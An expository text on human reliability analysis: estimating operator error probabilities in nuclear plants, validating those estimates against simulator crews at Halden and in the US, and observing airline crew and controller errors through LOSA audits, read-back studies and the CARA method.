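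The method separates two ways to fail. In one, the crew has enough time but makes a mistake, with probability Pc. In the other, the crew works correctly at a normal pace but the plant does not wait, with probability Pt. The overall HEP is

1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

Pc includes the effect of time pressure, because people who hurry make more mistakes. Pt covers only the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Without this division, an analyst might count a shortage of time twice.

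To calculate Pt, the analyst estimates a probability distribution for each of the two times. Suppose half of crews finish within 20 minutes and nine in ten take between 12 and 33 minutes. The time available is typically 30 minutes and falls between 22 and 42 minutes in nine accidents out of ten. If both times follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, Pt is about 13%. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, Pt drops to about 9%, which illustrates the NRC's warning that using a single value underestimates Pt. Halving the crew's rate of mistakes from 1% to 0.5% would barely change the overall HEP, so reducing it substantially would require a faster procedure or an earlier alarm.

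To estimate Pc, the analyst identifies the critical tasks, which must all succeed, and decides which of five mental functions each one needs: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, carrying out the action, and coordinating with other teams. Each failure probability assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. A failure of understanding, for instance, means that the crew noticed the right alarms but drew the wrong conclusion. The analyst then multiplies the chances of success across all functions and tasks to get the chance of avoiding a mistake, as in the ten-valve job.

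Three of the method's 20 factors set the base HEP of each function: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 have weights. A weight is the error rate with the condition present divided by the error rate without it, and the NRC takes these rates from published experiments and operating records. The analyst does not multiply the weights but adds up the increases:

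HEP = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor.

A weight of 5 adds 4 to a starting multiplier of 1, and a weight of 3 adds 2, so together they multiply the base human error probability (HEP) by 7. Multiplying the two weights would instead raise it by a factor of 15.

The recovery factor is 1 unless the analyst has specific grounds to raise it. The NRC is wary of raising it because the data behind the base HEPs come from people who already checked their own work or each other's. An analyst who divides the HEP by 10 because a supervisor will notice errors may be counting the supervisor's effect twice. The method also sets a minimum HEP for each function, which applies even when all conditions are good.

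### Whether the factors should be multiplied

Multiplying the factors assumes that each one affects the error rate independently of the others. This assumption can easily be wrong. The chemical plant operator's inexperience may well be why he is used to the wrong technique and why he misjudges the danger. The analyst multiplied by 1.8, 6 and 3.4, a combined factor of 37, for what may be one underlying problem. Using only the largest factor, 6, would reduce the HEP from 0.27 to 0.044.

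Even when the conditions are really separate, their joint effect may differ from the product. The choice of rule makes a large difference. For a nominal HEP of 0.01 and three conditions that each raise it fivefold on their own:

| Rule | HEP |
|---|---|
| Count only the strongest condition | 0.05 |
| Add the increases, as in IDHEAS-ECA | 0.13 |
| Multiply the odds, as in SPAR-H's correction | 0.56 |
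| Multiply the probabilities, as in HEART | 1.25 |

All four rules use the same judgement about each condition, but the highest possible answer, 0.56, is eleven times the lowest. Real analyses would not differ by exactly this much, because each method has its own multipliers.

Groth (2009) states the objection in most detail in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland. The sets in use ranged from a few factors to more than 50. Factors within almost every set depended on one another, but few methods let analysts account for this. Those that tried generally changed the multipliers but kept the same kind of formula, and Groth argued that a causal model would be more accurate.

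Her own model used records of events at nuclear plants from two collections, one at the University of Maryland and one that the NRC was building. She first rewrote the list of factors so that their definitions did not overlap, because two factors might otherwise appear together in the records only because they named the same thing. She then calculated how strongly the remaining factors were correlated and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of factors that varied together.

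The result was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to those it influences, and each factor has a probability that depends on the factors pointing to it. In such a network, poor training can make unfamiliarity more likely, and an analyst who learns that training was poor can revise the estimate for unfamiliarity without counting the training twice. Groth also looked for error contexts, which are combinations of factors that raise the probability of error by more than their separate effects combined. These resemble the traps that ATHEANA analysts search for, but Groth looked for them in data instead of relying on experts' imagination.

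Multiplying factors can overstate or understate the HEP. When the factors overlap, the product is too high, which may be acceptable to an engineer who wants an upper limit. But if some combinations are worse than their separate effects imply, as the idea of error contexts suggests, the product can be too low, and this is most likely in the situations that cause accidents.

There is little evidence for any particular network. Groth considered her procedure for building models more valuable than the models themselves, because the data were limited. Collections of events also show which conditions were present when something went wrong much better than they show how often the same conditions caused no problem, so they are a better guide to which factors occur together than to how much each one raises the HEP.

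Developers have mostly answered the objection by changing their methods. In CREAM, four of the nine conditions depend on others. If the analyst has rated one of these four neutral, they change the rating when most of the conditions it depends on affect reliability in the same direction. ATHEANA's experts judge the whole context at once, so they have no separate factors to multiply. Researchers have since rebuilt SPAR-H as a Bayesian network. The NRC tells IDHEAS-ECA analysts to rate the three base factors first, then skip any later factor that describes a difficulty they have already counted. For example, if a procedure makes operators choose among several strategies, the analyst counts that as task complexity and does not also penalize the procedure for requiring judgement.

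The simple formulas also have practical advantages. Boring and Blackman describe SPAR-H as reliable and easy to use, and industry and regulators use it widely. A reviewer can see every rating on one page and challenge it. A network with dozens of conditional probabilities is harder to review, and if experts supply most of those probabilities, the added structure may only make the guesswork harder to see.

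Direct measurement could show how factors combine, but it is impractical for reactor crews. Eight factors at two levels each make 256 combinations, and seeing about ten errors in each at a rate of 3 in 1,000 would take roughly 850,000 attempts. Analysts can still calculate the HEP under more than one rule, in the spirit of Bell and Swain's bounding analysis, to see whether the choice of rule affects the decision. AI agents' success also changes with conditions such as the wording of a task, but testers can rerun an agent under many combinations far more easily.

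## Simulator tests of whether the methods predict operators' errors

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra ran a benchmark exercise to test whether analysts studying the same task would estimate similar human error probabilities (HEPs). Fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed the same work at a German nuclear plant, which included a routine test and the operators' response to a plant disturbance. Their estimates differed widely, even between teams that used the same method. Much of the disagreement came from how the teams divided up the task and which errors they included. Nobody knew the true error rates, so the exercise could not show which teams were closest.

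In 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan, a British human reliability specialist, published a test of three methods against known error rates. Thirty practitioners each estimated HEPs for thirty tasks without knowing how often people had actually failed at them. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear fuel industry. About 38% of their estimates were within a factor of three of the true value, and 72% were within a factor of ten. No method was clearly more accurate than the others.

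A factor of ten in either direction is a lenient standard. If every true rate lay between 0.0003 and 0.03, someone who estimated 0.003 for every task would score 100%. Kirwan's more informative result is that the estimates of 23 of the 30 practitioners correlated significantly with the true values. Most could tell an error-prone task from a safe one, though more than a quarter of all estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

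### Fourteen crews in a simulated emergency

Kirwan's test did not cover whole crews handling an accident, which is where risk assessments most need HEPs. The first major test of that kind used a full-scale nuclear plant simulator at Halden, Norway. Analysts predicted how crews would perform, and the organizers compared the predictions with what the crews did. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the final results. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* says the main difference from earlier benchmarks was that this one compared the methods with data rather than with one another.

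All fourteen crews were licensed operators from a single plant. Each had three people, fewer than the plant would have in a real emergency, and a Halden staff member played the role of everyone outside the control room, speaking to the crew by telephone. The crews were used to panels and alarm tiles, so they first trained on Halden's computer screens. Each crew then handled an ordinary and a complicated version of each of two accidents.

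In the first accident, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, a large vessel where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water into steam. Reactor water then leaks into the steam side of the plant. The crew has to identify and isolate the leaking steam generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure until the leak stops, and shut off the emergency water injection. In the complicated version, a steam pipe also breaks and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak are missing.

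In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. The reactor can no longer get rid of its heat in the normal way, so the crew has to start "bleed and feed", a last-resort procedure that lets hot water out of the reactor through relief valves while pumps push cold water in. In the complicated version, two of the three steam generators had faulty level gauges.

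Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes produced fourteen analyses, using methods that included THERP, HEART, CREAM, SPAR-H and ATHEANA. They received the scenarios, the plant's procedures and details of the crews' training, and estimated an HEP for each action on a fixed list. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions finished reviewing them before seeing the crews' results.

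The organizers defined most failures by a deadline, because a crew that is slow with one action does not necessarily damage the reactor. Some deadlines came from what the plant's trainers expected, which the NRC concedes makes those definitions of failure somewhat artificial. Crews that failed had often just completed the action after the deadline. For example, every crew eventually found and isolated the leaking steam generator, and all of them kept control of the reactor.

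| Action | Crews that failed, ordinary version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency injection | 0 of 14 | not tested |
| Block a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes, indicator showing "open" | not tested | 0 of 7 |
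| Block a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes, indicator showing "closed" | not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes after that, having missed the first deadline | no crew reached this point | 0 of 7 |

Simulator problems left usable feedwater runs from only ten crews. Three of the actions accounted for 21 of the 26 failures, and in all three an important reading was missing or false. The clearest comparison is the relief valve. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve as open, and all seven dealt with it. The other seven had an indicator that read "closed" while the valve leaked, much like the one at Three Mile Island, and none blocked the valve in time. Clearer signs of the leak would have appeared only after the five-minute limit.

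The results are consistent with the central idea of ATHEANA, that some contexts make a wrong action look right. The experimenters created these contexts on purpose, so the results do not show how often they arise. Simulator tests can measure the chance of a wrong action given the context, which is one term in ATHEANA's formula, but the chance of the context has to come from elsewhere.

### What counting failures leaves out

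Scoring crews as pass or fail can describe their performance poorly. In the complicated feedwater accident, the procedure told crews to start bleed and feed when two steam generators fell below 12% full. Two faulty gauges were stuck above that level, so the displayed readings could never meet this condition. Three crews still started in time. Two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, and high pressure is a separate condition for starting. The third realized that the gauges were wrong but then waited so long that it succeeded only because its slowness at an earlier step had kept water in the steam generators for longer. An experienced former shift supervisor rated that crew 1 out of 5.

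Two of the seven crews that failed suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. Three others never displayed the trend lines that would have shown two levels ceasing to fall for no apparent reason. These crews had the same training, procedures and instruments but failed in different ways, whereas most of the methods assume one typical crew.

The small number of crews is a more serious limitation. The chance that all fourteen crews succeed is 87% if the true HEP for an action is 0.01, and 98.6% if it is 0.001. Seeing no failures therefore barely helps distinguish the two HEPs, and the NRC says the data are weak evidence about any HEP much lower than 0.05 to 0.1.

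For the feedwater actions, the analysts expressed this uncertainty with a standard Bayesian calculation that in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the record. After f failures among n crews, the average estimate is

(f + 0.5) / (n + 1).

If none of ten crews fail, this gives about 0.05 with a 90% range of 0.0002 to 0.17, so predictions almost a thousandfold apart could both fit. If seven fail, it gives 0.68 with a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.9. The study could therefore test predictions fairly well for hard actions but hardly at all for easy ones, which make up most of the entries in THERP's tables.

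To distinguish between the easy actions, the organizers also ranked all the actions by difficulty, using near misses and visible confusion as well as failures. No crew failed to cool the reactor in the complicated accident or to stop the injection in the ordinary one, but four crews had trouble with the cooling and none with the injection. The ranking is partly a matter of opinion. Pamela Nelson, who co-wrote the report, also belonged to a team whose predictions the study assessed, and several of her co-authors worked for organizations that had entered teams. The blind procedure guards against the most obvious bias, since the assessors could not interpret a prediction to fit the crews' results.

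### How the predictions compared

For each action in the tube-rupture accident, the HEPs from the fourteen analyses spanned about a factor of 100, even after the organizers excluded the highest and lowest. For the feedwater accident, the spread was about a factor of 10 or slightly more. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the teams had already discussed early results from the first accident when they analysed the second.

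Two competent teams could therefore disagree a hundredfold about how often operator error will contribute to core damage, with identical information about the plant.

Taken together, the analyses correctly ranked the four hardest actions in the tube-rupture accident but did not clearly separate the five easier ones. Individual analyses did worse. Many ranked the actions in an order that did not match the crews' experience, and some gave HEPs within a factor of two or three of each other to actions that their own written analysis described as very different.

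Many analyses also gave HEPs that were too low for the hardest actions, where the evidence was strongest. In the complicated feedwater accident, seven of ten crews missed the first deadline. Most analyses put the probability of missing it above 0.1, which was high enough to identify the action as difficult, but many of the estimates were below the range that the crews' results supported.

The NRC traces this optimism to two habits. Some analysts assumed that a crew needed no further judgement once it had opened the right emergency procedure, though crews must still decide such things as when to stop lowering the pressure and whether to believe a gauge. A team from Mexico's national university, using a simplified descendant of THERP called ASEP, made this assumption for the tube rupture and did worse there than on the feedwater accident. Other analysts correctly described the conditions that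 would cause the crews difficulty but did not raise the HEP to match. One of the two SPAR-H teams used much the same factors and weights for nearly every action in a scenario, so its HEPs could not reflect what made each action difficult.

The optimism matters most to anyone who wants an upper limit. ASEP's developer had justified its simplicity by saying that it would generally overestimate HEPs, and regulators often use a simple method for a quick, cautious first estimate. In the Halden results, no method was consistently high or low, and the same method might give one of the highest HEPs for one action and one of the lowest for the next. The NRC concluded that none of the methods, including SPAR-H and ASEP, appeared suitable for producing a cautious bound. Using a method with a reputation for caution therefore does not replace Bell and Swain's bounding analysis.

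The methods did better at finding causes. ATHEANA and MERMOS, a French method that also builds stories of how a crew might fail, frequently predicted the difficulties the crews ran into. Methods that rate a list of performance shaping factors missed some causes that were not on the list. For example, an analyst might rate the workload of an action itself and overlook a competing task, which is what distracted most crews from the falling water levels. But better predictions of the difficulties did not reliably lead to better HEPs. ATHEANA and MERMOS rely on expert judgement to turn a story into a probability, and the NRC called their numerical performance modest.

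### Dependence after a first failure

The feedwater accident also tested the assumption that "error begets error". Seven crews missed the first deadline, and the analysts had to predict how many would then miss the second. Most used THERP's dependence formulas. As a group, they predicted that the second deadline would be harder to meet than the first.

All seven crews met it, one with a minute to spare. By then the false gauges showed flat lines, which were easier to recognize as faults. The distracting work on the normal water supply had ended, and the crews had had more time to think. Changes in the plant had made the right decision simpler, but analysts usually judge dependence by features that stay the same, such as whether the same people are using the same procedure.

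The seven crews' successes are strong evidence against high dependence in this case but very weak evidence against moderate dependence. THERP's high dependence implies at least a 50% chance of a second failure, so all seven crews would avoid one less than 1% of the time. At moderate dependence the chance is at least 1 in 7, and all seven would avoid a second failure up to 34% of the time. Yang and Park's student data, by contrast, suggested more dependence than analysts usually assume. The two results are compatible if dependence varies with the situation, which would make any fixed set of levels a rough guide at best.

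### Separating the analysts from the methods

Every method in the Halden study except SPAR-H was applied by only one team, so the study could not show whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people using it. Two teams applied SPAR-H, and their human error probabilities for the same actions differed.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second experiment, designed to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team applying it. Several teams applied each method. The methods were ASEP, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and a combination of two techniques from the US power industry's research institute. Crews in an American plant's simulator faced three accidents, including a tube rupture and a loss of feedwater followed by a tube rupture.

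The US study's design also addressed complaints from the first study's analysts. Some had said they could not do a proper analysis without visiting the plant, watching crews and interviewing trainers, as they would in an ordinary risk assessment. Others thought their expertise in how American crews behave might have misled them about European ones. In the US study, the teams visited the plant and collected their own information.

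Teams using the same method still disagreed. Forester and colleagues trace the differences to several judgments the method left to the analyst. Teams gave different estimates of how long a crew would need. They followed different rules about when to give credit for recovery, sometimes out of caution. They put the same difficulty under different performance shaping factors, which have different multipliers. Even interviews with the plant's trainers left them with different impressions. Some teams made up for a method's weak treatment of diagnosis by going beyond its instructions, so a good result could reflect the analyst's skill as much as the method.

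The findings about individual methods largely agreed with those from Halden. This agreement makes it harder to attribute the first study's results to European crews or the lack of a plant visit, although better access might have improved particular analyses.

### The developers' defence

The Halden report, written by a group that included several people who had worked on HRA methods, interprets the results as showing "a lack of robustness" in the methods "rather than poor overall validity". It says the methods rest on reasonable models of behaviour and could often identify what would give crews trouble, but need clearer instructions so that different analysts apply them in the same way. It also says several teams checked their numbers less thoroughly than they would in a real assessment. Comparing the HEPs to see whether harder actions had higher values might have caught the analyses that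 gave every action nearly the same value.

The defence is partly convincing for the methods as a body of knowledge. But a user normally has one team's estimate, not an average over fourteen teams, and cannot tell whether that team is the one off by a factor of ten. SPAR-H's own documentation is more cautious, warning that analysts should not necessarily prefer SPAR-H to more detailed methods when an event needs close study. It suggests using ATHEANA's search to find out what the crew will face.

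The NRC's longer-term response was to combine the strengths of both kinds of method, a detailed account of how the crew might fail and a structured way to turn that account into a probability. This work produced the IDHEAS family, which includes IDHEAS-ECA. Clearer rules can reduce differences between analysts, but showing whether they also bring the HEPs closer to real failure rates requires a separate test against crews.

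Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, distinguish two uses of HRA. One is to estimate an overall failure probability for a decision such as licensing a plant. The other is to find and roughly rank the places where people may err, so that designers and managers can fix them. They argue that HRA probably has its greatest effect through the second use, which the simulator results also support better. If an analyst predicts that a faulty level gauge will delay the crew, the plant can change the procedure to tell operators to check the trend, and that change is useful whether the HEP is 0.2 or 0.7. Neither study helps much with a licensing decision that depends on whether an HEP is 0.001 or 0.01.

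### Collecting errors from routine training

Operators spend many hours in training simulators each year, and two databases use data from these sessions. For SACADA, which the NRC developed with a Texas nuclear plant, trainers record what each part of a training scenario demands of the crew before the session and how the crew did afterward. For HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, analysts go through records of licensed crews in simulators and count the errors and the opportunities for error in each type of task, such as reading a gauge or operating a switch.

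Counting opportunities fixes the main weakness of the event records that Groth used. The databases can also grow far beyond fourteen crews. A single session contains many small actions, so researchers can reach the thousands of attempts needed to measure errors that occur a few times in 1,000. But attempts by the same crew in the same session are not independent, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand separate trials.

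Such data can replace some of the judgement behind tables like THERP's, but they are less useful for predicting the failures that dominated at Halden. The crews that missed the bleed-and-feed deadline mostly failed because they believed false gauges, which they had read correctly, and not because they misread a number or turned the wrong switch. An analyst who counted their errors step by step might find very few, so multiplying step-level error rates would predict success, though seven of the ten crews missed the deadline. Error rates in training also differ from those in real operation, because crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong and know that no one will be hurt if they make a mistake.

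## Errors observed on airline flights and how aviation plans for them

Airlines can also observe their crews on ordinary flights. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat and records the difficulties the crew meets, the errors the pilots make and how they respond. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, trace the method to 1994, when the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines wanted to find out whether pilots used their training on everyday flights.

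The airline promises not to act against any pilot because of what an observer sees. Merritt and Klinect expect that without this promise, crews would put on an "angel performance" that would reveal no more than a formal check does. Observers train for five days, then practise on at least two flights and get feedback on their notes. Analysts check the coding of every record, and the airline's specialists compare the records with its procedures.

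### What the observers recorded

Merritt and Klinect's figures come from 4,532 flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, with at least one on about 80% of flights. Crews either missed or did nothing about roughly 45% of the errors. About 25% of all errors had a consequence: 6% led to another error, and 19% put the aircraft in what the auditors call an undesired state, such as flying too fast on the approach or heading down the wrong taxiway. A third of flights had at least one undesired state.

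Together, the 45% and the 25% imply that at least 20% of errors got no response and did no harm.

The errors were also unevenly spread across flights. If they had occurred at random, at an average of three per flight, about 5% of flights would have had none, but observers saw none on 20%. Positive dependence between errors, or a shared cause such as bad weather, would produce this clustering.

| Type of error | Example | Share of all errors | Share of errors with consequences |
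|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Missing a checklist item | about half | just under a quarter |
| Aircraft handling | Setting the wrong altitude in the autopilot | about a third | about three quarters |
| Communication | Repeating an instruction wrongly | about a sixth | a few per cent |

By these figures, more than half of handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because flying too fast can count as both the error and the undesired state. Even so, a simple count of errors would be a poor guide to risk. Checklist errors were the most common procedural error but made up only 5% of the errors with consequences, while errors in flying by hand made up 36%.

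*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports later figures from more than 20,000 flights, presented by James Klinect, who runs the organization that collects the audits. Observers had now seen at least one error on nearly every flight, but the share of flights with an undesired state was still about 35%. Observers may have become more willing to record small errors, which would raise the share of flights with an error but not the share with an undesired state.

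On 49% of flights, the crew broke a procedure on purpose, for example by running a checklist from memory. Flights without such a violation averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one violation and 7.5 on flights with two or more, though all three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties. Disregard for procedures may cause other errors, or careless crews may commit more violations and more errors. A strict observer would also tend to record more of each.

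Crews have some reason to think that violations are harmless. Klinect reported that 4% of flights had an unstable approach, meaning that the aircraft was outside set limits for speed, descent rate or alignment shortly before landing. Crews are supposed to abandon such an approach and go around, but they did so in 3% of cases. They landed uneventfully in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the runway's centre line in the other 10%. Continuing an unstable approach therefore usually leads to a normal landing and an on-time arrival.

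### Read-back errors on the radio

LOSA counts errors per flight, but an HEP is a rate of errors per opportunity, which researchers can measure from radio recordings. When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. This read-back is a recovery step that researchers can count.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US centres that control aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 read-back errors in 3,576 instructions, or 0.76%. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) found nine in 1,169 instructions at Kansas City, or 0.77%. The rate was nearly the same 24 years later, although Cardosi worked on both studies and the second followed the first's methods.

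Controllers missed three readback errors in the first study and two in the second. These 5 misses out of 36 errors (14%) are compatible with a true miss rate of about 5% to 30%. About one instruction in 950 was read back incorrectly and not corrected. In one case a controller cleared an aircraft to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller went on to give the local air pressure. Cardosi explains that people tend to hear what they expect to hear, so controllers are not fully independent checks on their own instructions.

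The correction rate also depends on the setting. Cardosi cites an earlier study in which controllers handling traffic near airports corrected only half of the read-back errors. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked on software to catch the errors that controllers miss. Such software would make its own mistakes, but the controller's expectations would not influence it.

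Longer instructions were harder for pilots to repeat. Pilots made errors on 0.4% of instructions with one piece of information and 1.4% of those with four. Instructions with five or more pieces accounted for about 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. Cardosi advised controllers to send two short messages instead of one long one.

The error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of heavy traffic and classed about 71% of pilots' replies as faulty. Most of these left something out, such as a word or part of a number. Only about 4% contained a wrong or transposed item. An analyst who needs an HEP for read-backs could find 0.8%, 4% or 71% in careful studies of the same kind of work. Swain and Guttmann's definition, an action outside the limits the system can tolerate, would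 rule out the 71% figure, since most omissions do no harm.

### Threats, errors and the second pilot

The audits led to a training method called threat and error management. A threat is anything outside the crew's influence that complicates the flight and needs attention, such as a thunderstorm, a late change of runway or a colleague's mistake on the loading sheet. Merritt and Klinect counted an average of 4.2 threats per flight and found that only 3% of flights had none. Crews handled about 90% of threats without making an error as a result.

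Pilots learn to expect threats and errors on every flight and to use each stage as a chance to recover. Suppose one pilot programs the autopilot for runway 26 Right when the controller has assigned 26 Left. The other pilot should catch the mistake when checking the entry. Otherwise, the aircraft turns towards the wrong runway. Merritt and Klinect advise the crew to switch off the autopilot at that point and fly to the correct runway by hand before working out what went wrong with the programming.

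About 30% of undesired states began with a threat that the crew had handled badly. The rest began with errors that the observers could not link to any threat. In the Halden simulator, by contrast, most failures occurred when an important reading was missing or false. This difference suggests that searching for misleading situations would miss many of the problems on ordinary flights.

Crew resource management is the part of pilots' training that teaches them to work together by sharing plans, dividing the work, and questioning a colleague who seems to be wrong. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, and the pilot monitoring watches that path and the other pilot's actions and speaks up about deviations. Because the two pilots have different jobs, the pilot monitoring should be a more independent check than someone who repeats the same work. Their independence is still limited because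 they share a plan, a cockpit and a chain of command.

Observers have often seen this check fail. According to Klinect, 81% of speed deviations during hand flying had consequences, and the pilot monitoring rarely called them out. Monitoring pilots were also more likely to speak up about an unstable approach when an outside threat contributed to it than when their colleague was flying badly. This suggests that they were sometimes reluctant to criticize, as well as sometimes failing to notice. On one flight, a controller told a crew to maintain 160 knots, and the captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction. The first officer offered to set 160 knots, but the captain refused and never informed the controller. Bell and Swain had allowed for similar deference by assuming that a control room crew would follow its supervisor's line of thought.

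The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) reports that crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring had three times as many errors with consequences as crews rated good or outstanding. Klinect had put the ratio at two a year earlier. However, the same observer rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, and someone who has just watched a crew miss several errors is unlikely to rate its monitoring as good. The guide also lists lack of feedback as a barrier to good monitoring. A pilot who stops watching for a minute usually finds that nothing has happened, so he does not learn that he was at risk. Vigilance experiments also show that people find it hard to keep watching for rare events.

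Some evidence suggests that the training helps. After an audit in 1996, Continental Airlines gave all its pilots a one-day course and set up committees to deal with the problems the observers had found. When observers returned in 2000, approaches outside the stability limits had fallen by 70%. The figure comes from the airline's safety director, and there was no comparison airline, so other changes at Continental may explain part of the fall.

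### A number for equipment, but not for pilots

Under US rule 25.1309 and its guidance document, AC 25.1309, the manufacturer of a new airliner must show that any catastrophic failure condition (roughly, one that would destroy the aircraft and kill many people) is "extremely improbable". In practice this means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flight to reach a billion hours. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

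Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100, which gave one per billion hours for each. Testing may not be able to show so low a rate.

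In its 1988 guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration said it was not feasible at the time to quantify the probability of crew errors. If a failure is easy to recognize and the response does not overload the pilots, the manufacturer may assume that they will respond correctly. In the earlier example of the broken pipe, this would mean replacing the operator's error probability of 0.003 with zero.

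Assumptions about how pilots will respond to a failure can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly recognize and counter an automatic system that wrongly pushed the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the system on two flights while other alarms were sounding. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

A second rule, 25.1302, deals with pilot error through design. Manufacturers must make controls and displays clear and predictable and, as far as practicable, give pilots the means to manage errors that can reasonably be expected. Regulators judge compliance largely by having pilots use the equipment in simulators and test flights, and they set no acceptable error rate. The rule excludes skill errors in manual flying, which were the largest group of errors with consequences in the LOSA archive. For those, aviation relies on training,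 procedures and the second pilot.

This approach does not require a precise HEP. Pilots and controllers leave about one read-back error uncorrected per 1,000 instructions, and no plausible improvement in human accuracy would reduce that rate to one in a billion. Designers instead try to ensure that a single ordinary mistake cannot cause a catastrophe and that the crew has time to notice it. The weakness of this approach is that it does not require anyone to calculate how often all the opportunities for recovery will fail together.

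### CARA puts a number on controllers

European air traffic management is an exception, because its safety assessments compare the whole system, including the controllers, with a numerical target. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, describe Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), which they built to supply the missing human error probabilities. The method keeps HEART's formula but replaces its task types with 13 that suit controllers and maintenance staff. Where several suitable studies existed, the developers averaged their error rates on a logarithmic scale. Six of the task types show the range:

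| Task | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Responding to a unique, trusted alarm that the controller both hears and sees | 0.0004 |
| Avoiding a slip of the tongue when giving an instruction | 0.002 |
| Managing routine traffic | 0.003 (provisional) |
| Spotting a routine conflict between aircraft | 0.01 (provisional) |
| Responding to a visual change on the display | 0.13 |
| Noticing an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 |

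As in HEART, the analyst then adjusts for conditions. Complex traffic can multiply the chance of error by up to 10. If the analyst judges the traffic to be 30% of the worst case, the chance of missing a routine conflict rises from 0.01 to 0.037.

Four of the 13 error probabilities are "holding values" pending better data. They cover spotting routine conflicts, solving them, planning aircraft in and out of a sector, and managing routine traffic, which make up much of a controller's ordinary work. Gibson and Kirwan also took CARA's maximum effects from older methods, including HEART, so outsiders cannot fully check where those numbers came from.

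Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA in three safety assessments and produced 27 human error probabilities. In the assessment of a landing guidance system, CARA's results were generally within a factor of ten of HEART's. They caution that this does not show that either method is reliable, and two methods that share a formula and many of their adjustments should agree fairly well. The assessment of a control tower display was more useful. In CARA's table, a controller is about 325 times more likely to miss a change on a screen than a dedicated alarm with both light and sound, which gave the designers a concrete reason to add an alarm.

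### What an observer can and cannot see

Observers on ordinary flights can count how often difficulties arise, which was not possible in the Halden study. They can also see deliberate shortcuts, and errors that nobody corrects because they have no consequences.

Crews may still behave better with an observer behind them, and those with the most to hide can decline to take part. Both effects probably make the measured error rates somewhat too low, although crews on half the flights broke procedures in front of the observer, sometimes after openly discussing it. Observers also have to guess at intentions. If a pilot omits the same callout four or five times, the observer codes it as deliberate, though the pilot may just be forgetful.

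Errors that both the crew and the observer miss never enter the archive. Suppose observers record 100 errors, 45 of which the crews missed or ignored, and nobody notices another 25. The true share of errors without a response would be 70 out of 125, or 56%. The published 45% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Radio recordings also miss some errors, because a pilot can read back an altitude correctly and then set the wrong one.

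The archive is also a poor source for estimating how often flights end in disaster. A third of flights enter an undesired state, but fewer than one airline flight in a million has a fatal accident. Nearly all undesired states must therefore end safely, and a sample of 4,532 flights, or even 20,000, is too small to show how the exceptions differ.

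## Experiments on how people keep long tasks reliable

Experimenters can test what makes errors more or less likely by keeping one group awake, or giving one group a second checker, and comparing it with another. Observers of airline crews can rarely identify such causes because they don't control the conditions. The experiments help explain how a skilled person who makes several errors an hour can still finish a day's work that the formula p^N implies is almost impossible.

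### How watching gets worse with time

Norman Mackworth devised the best-known test of sustained attention in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. According to Noyes, people watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. The US National Academies report that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later studies the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A watcher's hazard rate therefore rises early but does not keep rising indefinitely, whereas p^N implies a constant rate.

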